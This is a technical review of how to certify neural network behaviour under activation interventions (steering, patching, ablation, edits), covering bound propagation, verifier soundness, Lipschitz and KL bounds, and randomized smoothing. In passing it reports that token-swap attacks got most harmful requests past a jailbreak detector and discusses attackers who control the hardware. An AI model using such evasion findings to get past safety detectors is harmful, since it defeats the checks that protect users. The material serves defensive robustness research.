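Only the first row of the table is based on formulas alone. To reach later layers, Zhang and colleagues replace everything before them with a first-order approximation, built from the derivatives at the original activations, and add an error term for the curvature it omits. A proof would require the largest change in the derivatives anywhere in the box. Zhang and colleagues instead take the largest change among 30 sampled points and multiply the resulting error term by a safety factor, usually 1.5. The sampled maximum can be smaller than the true one but never larger, and 30 points are very few in a space of 6,144 dimensions. The rows marked "sampled" are therefore well-tested estimates, not strict proofs.

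The paper argues that soundness still holds because there is also a formula for a guaranteed error term, but that formula guarantees a result only if the certificate uses it. On a four-layer toy model, the guaranteed term was 75 to 2,000 times larger than the sampled one, so a certificate that used it would probably succeed far less often.

The next-token experiment shows that this problem occurs in practice. Zhang and colleagues bounded the 20 most likely tokens with a polynomial zonotope. For the other 50,237, they used 20 sampled interventions to estimate how far the model's final vector can move. When they multiplied that estimate by a safety factor of 1.5, an attack broke the certificates for two prompts. Raising the factor to 2 removed both errors but lowered the certified share at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. They then report no violations in their 150 GPT-2 tests. Those tests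 include the two cases that led them to change the factor, so they provide little evidence about whether 2 is enough elsewhere.

In the first layer, at a radius of 0.005, the method certified the share-of-attention claim in 85.4% of 480 cases, but the attack found a violation in 55.2%. At least 195 cases must therefore have both a certificate and a counterexample, one of which is wrong. The certified entropy ranges were also narrower on average than the ranges the search observed. Zhang and colleagues count the share-of-attention discrepancy in their method's favour. The figures for the top attention target are below the maximum that the attack's results allow and use a different formula, so they may well be correct, but they also need an independent check.

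### One direction instead of a ball

A single steering direction with a capped coefficient should be easier to verify than a full ball. This is an inference from image networks, where small input sets are much easier to verify. Suppose a method can certify balls with a radius of 0.1% of the activation's norm. If a steering vector has the same norm as the activation and its coefficient ranges from −1 to 1, it traces a line segment that 1,000 such balls can cover. Adding the same vector at every token doesn't change that count, because there is still only one coefficient.

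Zhang and colleagues come close to testing this on BERT-tiny, a two-layer sentiment classifier with 4.4 million parameters. They took five paraphrases of a sentence and let the model's input vectors move from their average along five directions, one towards each paraphrase, capping the coefficient for each. This set was up to 3,500 times as wide as their usual box, yet they still certified the top attention target of one first-layer head in 43 to 57% of cases. The scores there are exact quadratics because no layer normalisation comes before them. The advantage may shrink with depth, because even a single coefficient passes through every later attention step and normalisation, and the pieces would have to be much shorter where the margin is small.

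### How rounding and bugs can void a proof

Verifiers and networks both run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. With 32-bit numbers, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1. Rounding can undermine a proof in two ways. The verifier may round a slightly negative lower bound up to a positive one, or the running network may add its terms in a different order and produce an output that exact arithmetic rules out. A tool can prevent the first error by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of soundness for calculations on ordinary processors. Preventing the second error requires a bound that covers every order in which the hardware might add the terms, and Szász and colleagues showed that verification can fail without one.

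Rounding is a larger issue for language models because they usually run with 16-bit numbers. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding can change an entry of that size by more than 0.001, the most that Zhang and colleagues allow an intervention to change it.

In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a claim on one machine but not on another, so they published two sets of scores, one exact and one with a tolerance of 0.000001. Earlier rules also accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted input set, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same claim. The 2026 rules require a counterexample to lie exactly inside the set. If its output on the reference software falls short of violating the claim by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points but cannot overturn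 another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on how the software runs the network.

Ordinary mistakes in a verifier can be more serious than rounding errors. SoundnessBench tests for them using claims with planted counterexamples, so any reported proof must be false. The 2025 competition used 50 such claims about a network with 1.7 million parameters. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every claim, though its team had proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found 30 counterexamples and reported 12 false proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 false proofs. These false proofs still earned points under the exact scoring but were penalised under the scoring with a tolerance.

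Sampling can fail badly even with 30 inputs. SobolBox searches for violations and reports a claim as safe if its search suggests there are none. On the text benchmark, it declared 795 of the 1,080 claims safe. α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 647, which left at most 433 true claims, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong. Its developer describes these answers as unsound. On CIFAR-100, NNV reported 190 proofs out of 200 and took first place under the exact scoring. Under the scoring with a tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong. The result is probably explained by NNV's statistical mode for large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

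Such errors come to light only when somebody has a counterexample. The vision transformer benchmark is poor at exposing them, because its designers filtered out the images with known counterexamples. The way people write verifiers also raises a question of trust. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. One remedy is for verifiers to output proofs that a small separate program can check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

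### How far this is from current language models

The steering experiments of Aparin and Gaintseva included a model with 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG16 and 200 times as many as GPT-2 medium. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights alone take up 140 gigabytes, while the GPU that α,β-CROWN used in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. More hardware can solve the memory problem, but the bounds also have to stay tight in deeper and wider networks. At the same radius, the certified share in the second layer fell from 47.9% in GPT-2 small to 13.5% in GPT-2 medium, whose vectors have only a third more dimensions, even with an error term estimated by sampling.

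Even a late intervention leaves a large computation to bound. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers, and after an intervention just before the last one, a verifier still has to bound that layer and the final scores. The layer alone has about 850 million parameters, six times as many as VGG16, and it contains attention and normalisation steps that VGG16 lacks.

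## Can Lipschitz constants, derivatives or random noise give cheaper guarantees?

Intervening just after the last layer, rather than just before it, leaves little more than one matrix multiplication to bound, and the exact answer fits on one line. Most of the methods that need less computation are attempts to extend that answer to earlier layers by replacing everything in between with a single number, such as the largest factor by which those layers can amplify a change.

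### The exact answer at the output matrix

Let h be the final token's vector after the last normalisation. The logit of token i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is the token's row in the output matrix W and bᵢ is a constant, which many models leave out. If we add a vector u to h, the margin of token i over token j becomes

zᵢ − zⱼ + (wᵢ − wⱼ) · u

This is the linear case from the start, with wᵢ − wⱼ as the sensitivity g, so token j can catch up with token i only if

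length of u ≥ (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector. With a logit gap of 4 and rows that lie 2 apart, the radius is 2. Since the margin is exactly linear here, this certified radius is also the true safe radius.

To guarantee that token i stays in first place, we take the smallest such ratio over all other tokens. The runner-up doesn't always have the smallest ratio. A token that is 5 logits behind, but whose row is 4 away from token i's, needs a vector of length only 1.25 to catch up. Some tokens may be unable to take first place with a vector of any length. For example, if a token's row and constant are the averages of those of two other tokens, its logit is always the average of their logits, so it can never beat both.

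People steer at this point in the network. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate vector before the output matrix at every generated token, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The formula gives an exact guarantee for any one of those tokens, with the text before it fixed, even in models too large for any general verifier.

In some models the same argument also works before the last normalisation. Llama models divide the vector by its root mean square and multiply each entry by a fixed gain, without adding constants. The division scales all logits by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. If the gains are all 1 and the normalisation divides by 5, a radius of 2 after normalisation corresponds to a radius of 10 before it.

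### Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant

For earlier interventions, the margin is no longer linear. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. If L is such a constant for the margin, an intervention of length r lowers the margin by at most Lr, and therefore

certified radius = margin / L

At the output matrix, L is ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, but often only a constant for the whole list of logits is available. A logit change of length 1 can lower one logit by 0.71 and raise another by 0.71, which reduces the margin by 1.41. The radius is then margin / (√2 × L), where L is the constant for the whole list. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give this formula for classifiers in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If W stretches some vector tenfold, the formula certifies a radius of only 0.28 in the example above, where the exact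 radius is 2.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid constant for the whole stack. A matrix's constant is its largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. ReLU has constant 1. A transformer layer adds a block's output to the layer's input, so the layer's constant is at most 1 plus the block's. If each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers had a constant of 2, the product would be 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, and a margin of 3 would give a radius of about 10⁻¹⁴.

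Such products are usually far too large, because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. Suppose one matrix multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has constant 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged, and the true constant is 1. Over a few steps the loss can be tolerable. *WARP* (2026), a method for repairing errors in text classifiers, uses the product of two matrix norms to certify a radius for changes to an activation near the output. (If the margin is a difference of two logits, the factor √2 belongs in that formula as well.)

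### Attention has no global constant

The product rule fails for attention. Kim and colleagues proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its input vectors can be arbitrarily long. The problem arises near a token whose vector is zero. That token's attention scores are all zero, so it attends equally to every token, however long their vectors are.

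Suppose each vector has a single entry, and the query, key and value all equal that entry. If the current token is 0 and the two earlier tokens are M and −M, the output is the average of all three, which is 0. If the current token moves to 3/M, its scores with the earlier tokens become 3 and −3, almost all the attention goes to M, and the output rises to about 0.95M. With M = 10, a move of 0.3 shifts the output by about 9.5, a factor of 32. With M = 100, a move of 0.03 shifts it by about 95, a factor of more than 3,000. The factor grows without limit as M grows, so no number L is large enough for every M.

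Real transformers normalise vectors before attention, which limits M. *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021) shows that attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded region, though *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the known bounds grow with the length of the text and of the vectors. But the normalisation itself can magnify a small change by up to 1/√ε, where ε is the small constant that the model adds to the variance. In GPT-2, ε is 0.00001, so each normalisation can magnify a change by up to about 316 times. A complete transformer of this type therefore has a global Lipschitz constant, but it is too large to certify anything useful.

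### Local constants and derivatives

For a guarantee, the Lipschitz constant only has to hold inside the intervention set. We choose a radius r, find a constant L(r) that holds within the ball of that radius, and certify the whole ball if r × L(r) is smaller than the margin. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses this method for one attention layer to build test cases with known answers. It shows that each token's highest attention score stays at the same position throughout the set, bounds how far the layer's output can move, and then relies on a large margin and a known constant for the rest of the network.

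Derivatives allow a slightly better bound. Let m be the margin, g its gradient at h, and K a limit on how much the gradient can change per unit of distance within the ball. Then an intervention of length r leaves a margin of at least

m − r‖g‖ − ½Kr²

The linear example at the start had m = 3, ‖g‖ = 1.5 and a safe radius of 2. With K = 1, the formula certifies a radius of 1.37. A local Lipschitz constant certifies only 1.14 from the same information, because it uses the steepest slope in the ball, 1.5 + r, for the entire distance.

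Both depend on a proved limit that holds everywhere in the ball, not just at sampled points. To prove one, a verifier has to propagate bounds through the derivative formulas. These contain the same products and divisions that make ordinary bounds loose, so most of the reduction in computation is lost.

### Bounding the change in the output distribution

Two steering papers limit the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without steering. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities, and it is zero only if they are identical. A small enough value implies a negative guarantee, because no token's probability can change by more than √(KL/2), by Pinsker's inequality. If the divergence is at most 0.001, no probability can change by more than about 0.022, so the most likely token stays in first place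 if it led by more than 0.045. Unlike a positive margin, this also limits what can happen when the model samples, because an unwanted token's probability can rise by at most about 0.022.

For vectors added just before the output matrix, Entesari and colleagues proved that, at any one token,

KL ≤ ½‖Wu‖²

This holds for a vector of any length. The proof assumes only that the softmax's output changes by no more than the logits do. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the output changes by at most half as much, which would improve the bound to ¼‖Wu‖².

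Their steering method instead uses an approximation of the divergence based on Fisher information, equal to half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the model's original probabilities. The approximation is accurate for short vectors, but it can be badly wrong for the kind of change that a safety guarantee should exclude. Suppose an unwanted token has a probability of 0.1% and steering raises its logit by 10 without changing the others. Its probability rises to about 96%. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.05, but the true value is 6.4. The proved bound is 50, which is loose but correct.

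Their main theorem concerns the gradient of the KL divergence over a whole response. It bounds the error of the approximate gradient at one position by a sum of terms, each of which grows with the product of two vector lengths. One term has a factor of √V, where V is the vocabulary size, and √V is about 224 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The bound holds at every length but soon exceeds the gradient itself as the length grows. With a single position and an output matrix that stretches no vector, this happens at a length of one sixth.

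In the experiments on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the optimised vectors for a response had a combined length of about 340. The measured divergence, summed over the response, was 47.5, but the bound based on length alone would allow about 58,000 even if the output matrix stretched no vector. Length also predicted the effect poorly. Without the Fisher penalty, the vectors were 1.4 times as long and the divergence was 3.4 times as large. If divergence grew with the square of the length, it would only have doubled.

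Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, treat the harder case of a vector added in a middle layer. They steer reasoning models towards shorter working, and they want to choose the strength γ so that the output distribution barely changes. Let v be the steering direction, a the length of the first-order change in the logits per unit of γ, and L now a limit on how fast the Jacobian changes along v. The logits then move by at most aγ + ½Lγ², and

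KL ≤ ¼(aγ + ½Lγ²)²

The derivation is sound if the assumption about L holds, but the values used for a and L are not upper bounds. The value for a is the median first-order change at 50 activations, so half of those activations had a larger change. The value for L is the 95th percentile of the curvature at the same 50 activations, and the points between them were not checked.

The formula also treats the intervention as a change to one token, with everything else fixed. In practice, the vector is added at every generated token, so later layers also read altered keys and values from earlier tokens.

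| Step | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| KL ≤ ½‖Wu‖² at one token | Entesari and colleagues | Proved for any length |
| Fisher approximation of the KL | Entesari and colleagues | Accurate only for small steps |
| Limit on the error in the KL gradient | Entesari and colleagues | Proved for any length, useful only for small steps |
| KL ≤ ¼ × squared length of the logit change | Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram | Proved |
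| Jacobian changes at a rate of at most L | Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram | Assumed |
| Values of a and L | Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram | Estimated from 50 activations |
| Earlier tokens stay unsteered | Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram | Untrue after the first generated token |

Their target was a divergence of 0.001. If the formula held at every token, steering would never change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by more than about 9%. Yet steering shortened the reasoning by up to 67%. Small shifts can add up over thousands of tokens, but the true divergence may also have often been above the target. The method is a sensible way to choose a steering strength, and the strength it gave was close to the point where accuracy began to fall, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular prompt.

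### Adding random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids bounding the network at all. To apply it to activations, we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of h, run the remaining layers, and record the model's top token. We repeat this many times and let the majority decide. If a token wins with probability p under the noise, the majority vote stays the same for every added vector shorter than

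radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst case, a flat boundary with the model answering "Italy" on one side and "France" on the other. If "Italy" is the answer in 99% of the noisy runs, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from h, and an intervention has to move h that far before the runs split evenly. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no other arrangement of answers with the same 99% can lose its majority after a smaller move. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises this result and applies it to changes in a model's weights. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so it also covers networks with attention and normalisation.

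The guarantee is statistical because we can only estimate p. If 688 noisy runs all give the same token, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. Showing that p is at least 0.999 takes about ten times as many runs but increases the radius by only a third. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual can suffice with little loss. The remaining risk of error is of a more acceptable kind than in ordinary sampling of interventions, because it comes from noise that the verifier draws. If the estimate of p is correct, the guarantee covers every intervention in the ball, including any that an attacker has optimised.

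The difficulty is the amount of noise, which in d dimensions has a typical length of σ√d, or 32 for σ = 0.5 and 4,096 dimensions. The model has to give the same answer in 99% of runs with noise 27 times as long as the longest intervention the guarantee covers. Changing σ doesn't help, because it scales both lengths equally. Using fewer dimensions reduces the ratio, so if the guarantee only has to cover a few directions, the noise can be confined to them.

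| Intervention set | Dimensions | Typical noise length for a radius of 1.16 |
|---|---|---|
| One steering direction | 1 | 0.5 |
| Subspace | 5 | 1.1 |
| Ball at one token | 4,096 | 32 |
| Ball at each of 19 tokens | 77,824 | 139 |

Smoothing along one known steering direction therefore requires little robustness from the model. Certifying a ball at one token is harder. Even for the weakest steering that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, about 10% of the activation's norm, it would require noise almost three times as long as the activation. Smaller radii may be realistic. In Turner and colleagues' test, random vectors slightly shorter than GPT-2-XL's activation did not change the character of its completions. If the model's next token also stayed the same for 99% of such vectors, smoothing would certify a radius of nearly 6% of the norm. CROWN's bounds on single attention heads were already too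 loose to use at a radius of 1%.

But that certificate would cover only the smoothed model, a new function that returns the average or majority of the original's outputs over the noise. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that a smoothed model can perform no better than the original does on perturbed inputs. They also found that random changes to a prompt often shift a language model's average output away from its output on the clean prompt. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the noisy model and run it repeatedly, and an attacker who controls the hardware can switch the noise off.

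*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) smoothed the internal activations of image classifiers with noise levels σ from 0.01 to 0.30, and the smoothed classifiers kept 100% accuracy on an easy benchmark at every noise level. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) smoothed safety detectors by randomly replacing tokens in the prompt. A detector based on GPT-4o kept its verdict for any change of up to 2.02 tokens on average. One based on Llama-3-8B reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix. These certificates concern text, not activations, but they show that smoothing works on models far too large for bound propagation.

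### Models built to be certifiable

The other way to get guarantees with little computation is to train the network for them. Brau and colleagues describe image classifiers in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, for example because training keeps each weight matrix orthogonal, so that it rotates vectors without stretching them. The product of the constants is then also at most 1, and the certified radius can be computed from one ordinary run of the network. The training objective also pushes the margins up, because a smaller constant doesn't enlarge the radius if the margin shrinks with it, as happens when all logits are divided by 10. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of such convolutional networks.

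Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, found that enforcing these bounds reduced accuracy. They trained language models with 145 million parameters. To enforce the bounds, they removed layer normalisation, rescaled the attention scores, replaced the sum x + block(x) with a weighted average, and limited the norm of every weight matrix during training.

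| Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary training) | 39.4% |

With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, a margin of 3 gives a radius far below the smallest positive number bfloat16 can represent, about 10⁻⁴⁰. The bound is probably very loose, because the largest activation entry in that model was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

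Even the bound of 10 is weaker than it seems, because Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square over all entries. If two logits out of 50,000 each move 1.5 toward the other, a margin of 3 between them disappears, but the root mean square change is less than 0.01. A bound of 10 therefore guarantees that margin only against input changes of up to about 0.001, in a model whose input vectors have a root mean square of at most 1.

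Thapliyal gave up attention in the part to be certified and used a state space model, which updates a hidden state at each word:

xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + Buₜ

Here uₜ is the vector of the current word, and A and B are fixed matrices. An attacker may change every entry of every word vector by up to δ. Let ‖A‖ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of A, and ‖B‖ the same for B. At each step, the uncertainty in the state grows by at most δ‖B‖, after A has multiplied the earlier uncertainty by at most ‖A‖. If ‖A‖ is below 1, the update is a contraction, and however long the text is, the uncertainty never exceeds

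δ‖B‖ / (1 − ‖A‖)

This limit is 10 times δ‖B‖ when ‖A‖ is 0.9, and 1,000 times when it is 0.999. Thapliyal trained a toy classifier of toxic comments, with eight state entries and texts of up to 64 words, and added a penalty whenever ‖A‖ exceeded 1. The penalty is zero below 1, so training left ‖A‖ at 0.999. Without the penalty, ‖A‖ was 1.091. Over 64 words, the same calculation bounds the uncertainty at about 62 times δ‖B‖ with the penalty and about 2,900 times without it.

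| Change allowed per entry (δ) | Certified with the penalty | Certified without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 41.0% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 9.7% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 0% |

In a series of models trained with different penalties, the intervals widened sharply as ‖A‖ approached 1, and above 1 certification at δ = 0.001 collapsed. Uncertainty can stay bounded when ‖A‖ is above 1, so Thapliyal overstates the result in calling this the exact boundary between certifiable and uncertifiable classifiers. For example, a matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has ‖A‖ = 2.5, but applying it repeatedly eventually shrinks every vector. The intervals can also be inexact because bounding each state entry separately ignores how the entries are related, as in the two-neuron example. For a linear model, the true range follows directly from the products of A, B and the output weights.

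The certified changes are also tiny. A δ of 0.0001 is smaller than the average change in a word's vector when someone drops a letter. At a δ of 0.001, the main obstacle was small margins. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average score of 0.14, about as large as the uncertainty.

The proof doesn't extend to the larger detector in the same paper, which reads prompts as word vectors from a 130-million-parameter model and flags attempts to obtain harmful answers. Attacks that swapped individual tokens got 93% to 100% of plainly worded harmful requests past it. A logistic regression on the average word vector separated harmful from harmless prompts better on all three benchmarks. Because the regression is linear, its certificate is as simple as the one at the output matrix, although Thapliyal argues that the recurrent detector is still worth having because the regression offers no certificate.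 If every entry of every word vector can change by up to δ, the regression's score can change by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights. The verdict can't change as long as that is less than the distance from the score to the decision threshold.

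## What has been proved so far about patches, edits and steering?

Most certificates for internal activations cover any vector up to a size limit. Interpretability researchers usually intervene in more specific ways, by patching, ablation or steering. Two papers have proved worst-case claims about such interventions on small networks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) fixes the input and lets the patches vary, while *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) fixes the edit and lets the inputs vary. An attacker who runs a model on their own hardware can choose both the input and the intervention, so a guarantee against that attacker has to let both vary.

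### Circuits that withstand every permitted patch

A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to produce some behaviour on its own. To test this, researchers patch everything outside the circuit, usually with zeros or average activations, and check that the output stays about the same. The result can depend on the replacement values, so Hadad and colleagues required the output to stay about the same for every patch in a set.

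Let x be an image and Z the set of all images that differ from x by at most ε in each pixel. A circuit is patching-robust if

for every z in Z: |f_C(x, z) − f(x)| ≤ δ

Here f(x) is the full network's logit for the correct class, and f_C(x, z) is the same logit when the circuit processes x but every component outside the circuit has the value it would have on z. This is a negative guarantee, because it proves that no patch in the set moves the logit by more than the tolerance δ. The predicted class could still change, because another class's logit might rise.

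Verifiers normally analyse one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join two copies into a larger network that α,β-CROWN can analyse. One copy runs the full network on z, and the other runs the circuit on x, taking the values of the patched components from the first copy. The input z varies, while x is fixed except for a range of 0.00001 around it that keeps the verifier numerically stable.

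To find a circuit, they started with the whole network and tried to remove one component at a time, beginning with the last layers. They removed a component only if the verifier proved that the remaining circuit was still patching-robust. For comparison, they ran the same search with ordinary zero or mean patching and checked the resulting circuits with the verifier. Each circuit had to work for three test images. For the runway network, which estimates a number instead of choosing a class, they compared that number.

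| Dataset | Robust with zero patching | Robust with mean patching | Robust with certified search | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 5,409 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 715 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 176 s |

The ordinary searches took a fraction of a second. The certified search reaches 100% by design, because it never accepts a circuit without a proof. The other columns show that many circuits that pass the usual test fail for some nearby patch. How many fail depends strongly on ε. On the digit network, 87% of the zero-patching circuits were robust at ε = 0.005, but only 1.2% at ε = 0.05.

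The percentages exclude cases where the verifier timed out on an ordinary circuit. On CIFAR-10 that happened in 31% of cases, so the true share for zero patching could be from 32% to 63%. Some certified circuits were also large. On CIFAR-10 they kept about 66 of 72 filters, so each guarantee covers patches to only about six. On the digit network, which has 34 neurons and about 10,000 parameters, the search could leave about half the neurons outside the circuit.

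### Why these patches do not cover steering

Every patch in this set consists of activations the network computes on an image close to x. If ε is zero, the only patch is the network's own activations on x, so even an empty circuit passes. A steering vector can push the activations to values that no permitted input produces.

In language models, even allowing patches from every possible prompt would not close this gap. Mishra and colleagues proved that steered states almost never match those of real prompts. Their theorem covers random vectors and the most common kind of steering vector, the difference between the average activations on two groups of prompts. Someone could build a vector that makes the activation at one token equal to the activation on another prompt, but Mishra and colleagues also proved that the two runs would then almost surely differ again at the next token.

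All the values in a patch must also come from the same image. A small network from Hadad and colleagues' proofs shows why this matters. It has one input x between 0 and 1, two identical neurons a = b = max(0, x), and the output

a − b + x

The two neurons cancel, so the output is always x. If we patch both with their values on another input z, they still cancel and the output is still x. If we patch only a, the output becomes z − x + x = z, so the patch controls it completely. A guarantee for patching both neurons together therefore doesn't cover patching only one of them.

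Hadad and colleagues prove that a guarantee does extend to smaller sets of patched components under certain conditions. The main condition is that any mixture of activations from different permitted images must itself be the activations of some permitted image. Neurons that respond to the same pixels often violate this, as a and b do. A ball of added vectors doesn't have this problem, because setting some entries of a vector to zero never makes it longer.

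### One edit, many inputs

Uddin and colleagues ask whether an edit has removed one skill from a network and left another intact. Their simplest networks have two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and two outputs. Output A should be positive if the first input is high, and output B if the second is high. Let g be the edited network, and let R and S be sets of inputs on which A and B used to be positive. The main claims are

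removal of A: for every x in R, g_A(x) ≤ 0

preservation of B: for every x in S, g_B(x) > 0

A further claim requires B to stay off where it should be off. The edit can be an ablation, a weight change, or steering. Adding a steering vector v to neuron inputs Wx + b gives Wx + (b + v). A fixed steering vector is therefore equivalent to a new bias, so the verifier can treat the steered network as an ordinary network.

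This study fixes the edit and varies the inputs, whereas a guarantee over many interventions would vary the edit. Its certified radii measure how far R or S can expand in every coordinate before the claim fails, not how large an intervention may be.

For piecewise-linear networks, Uddin and colleagues use Z3, an SMT solver that calculates with exact fractions. They also applied it to a small transformer whose attention uses a threshold instead of the softmax. One query covers every sequence of six tokens, together with small changes to the tokens' vectors. To avoid checking the sequences one by one, they let each token's vector be any weighted average of the vocabulary's vectors. This larger set includes the vectors of all the real tokens, so a proof for the set also holds for those tokens.

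They removed skill A from this transformer by ablating one attention head and three feed-forward neurons. The solver proved that skill A stays removed up to a radius of 0.0156 and that skill B is preserved up to 0.0125. Skill B's radius was 0.0344 before the edit, so the edit made skill B less robust.

The exact method stops working at small sizes. With one head, eight numbers per token and six tokens, a query for the unedited model took 230 seconds. With twelve numbers per token, the query exceeded the 300-second time limit. With eight tokens, the weighted averages made the bounds too loose for a proof.

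They therefore switched to CROWN for a standard transformer with softmax and layer normalisation. The model has two layers, four heads and 64 numbers per token, and 448 numbers may vary. They found no separate group of heads and neurons responsible for skill A, so they removed the skill by blocking attention at particular positions. The table compares the certified radii with the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded.

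| Claim | Certified radius | Attack succeeds at |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A is gone | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B is intact, first claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B is intact, second claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

The true radii lie between the two columns. Although the edit is fixed, these results cover a set of activation interventions, because changing a token's vector before the first layer is itself an intervention. No change of up to 0.0091 to those 448 numbers brings skill A back. These changes are small, however, since replacing one token with the most similar other token moves its vector about 324 times as far.

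An edited network can also meet this definition of removal and still respond to the feature that the skill depends on. To measure this, Uddin and colleagues gave the solver two copies of the edited network, whose inputs differ only in the feature that skill A depends on, and bounded the difference between the two A outputs. In one toy network, the edit reduced this difference from 22 to less than 0.001. In another, it fell only from 63 to 10, although the solver had proved removal. Output A in that network still varies a great deal below zero, so a second intervention that raised it might bring the skill back. In the threshold transformer, the difference was exactly zero.

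### Earlier proofs about edits

Uddin and colleagues present their work as the first to certify what an interpretability edit does to behaviour across a continuous region. Researchers had already proved other kinds of edits correct for infinitely many inputs. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) started from the output they wanted and calculated a weight change that guarantees it. For example, their method can repair a digit classifier that fails on foggy images, so that it is correct for every amount of fog on the line between a clear image and a foggy one.

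Changing a weight in a ReLU network is hard to analyse because it affects both which neurons are on and what those neurons pass forward. Sotoudeh and Thakur separated the two effects by making two copies of the network, using the unedited copy to decide which neurons are on and editing only the other. For any given input, the output is then a linear function of the change to one layer's weights, so a linear program can find the smallest change that gives the required output. For a line or a plane of inputs, checking a finite list of key points is enough, because the network is linear between them.

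The same linearity would make a negative guarantee easy to prove, but only for the two-copy network. For a given input, a single formula would give the worst weight change within a box, just as one gives the worst vector at a language model's output matrix.

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, removed the need for the second copy. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, edited sentiment classifiers based on the language model BERT so that small changes to an input provably don't alter the answer. Their *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) enforced constraints on the gradients of much larger models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but these constraints don't rule out any particular output.

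### Letting the input and the intervention vary together

Suppose skill A is active whenever

2x − 1 + v > 0

where x is an input and v is the amount of steering added to one neuron. If v is fixed at 0.1, the skill is off for every x from 0 to 0.4, which is a guarantee of the kind that Uddin and colleagues prove. If x is fixed at 0.2, the skill stays off for every v up to 0.6, which is a guarantee over interventions. To cover every x from 0 to 0.4 and a range of v at the same time, v may not exceed 0.2. The combined guarantee allows less steering because it has to hold for the most vulnerable input.

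The combined claim for a whole network is

for every x in R and every v in V: g_A(x, v) ≤ 0

where V is a set of steering vectors. Uddin and colleagues' exact encoding could handle this with little change. The steering vector is only added to the neurons' inputs, so the problem stays linear between the ReLUs when v becomes a variable. The solver would look for one x and one v that violate the claim together. In their softmax transformer, a steering vector shared by all tokens would add 64 variables to the existing 448. They didn't run such a query, and proved each steering strength separately instead.

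Weight edits are harder to include because, if both a weight and the activation it multiplies can vary, the network contains a product of two unknowns, as attention does. Z3's linear arithmetic can't represent such products exactly, but bound propagation can enclose them between planes.

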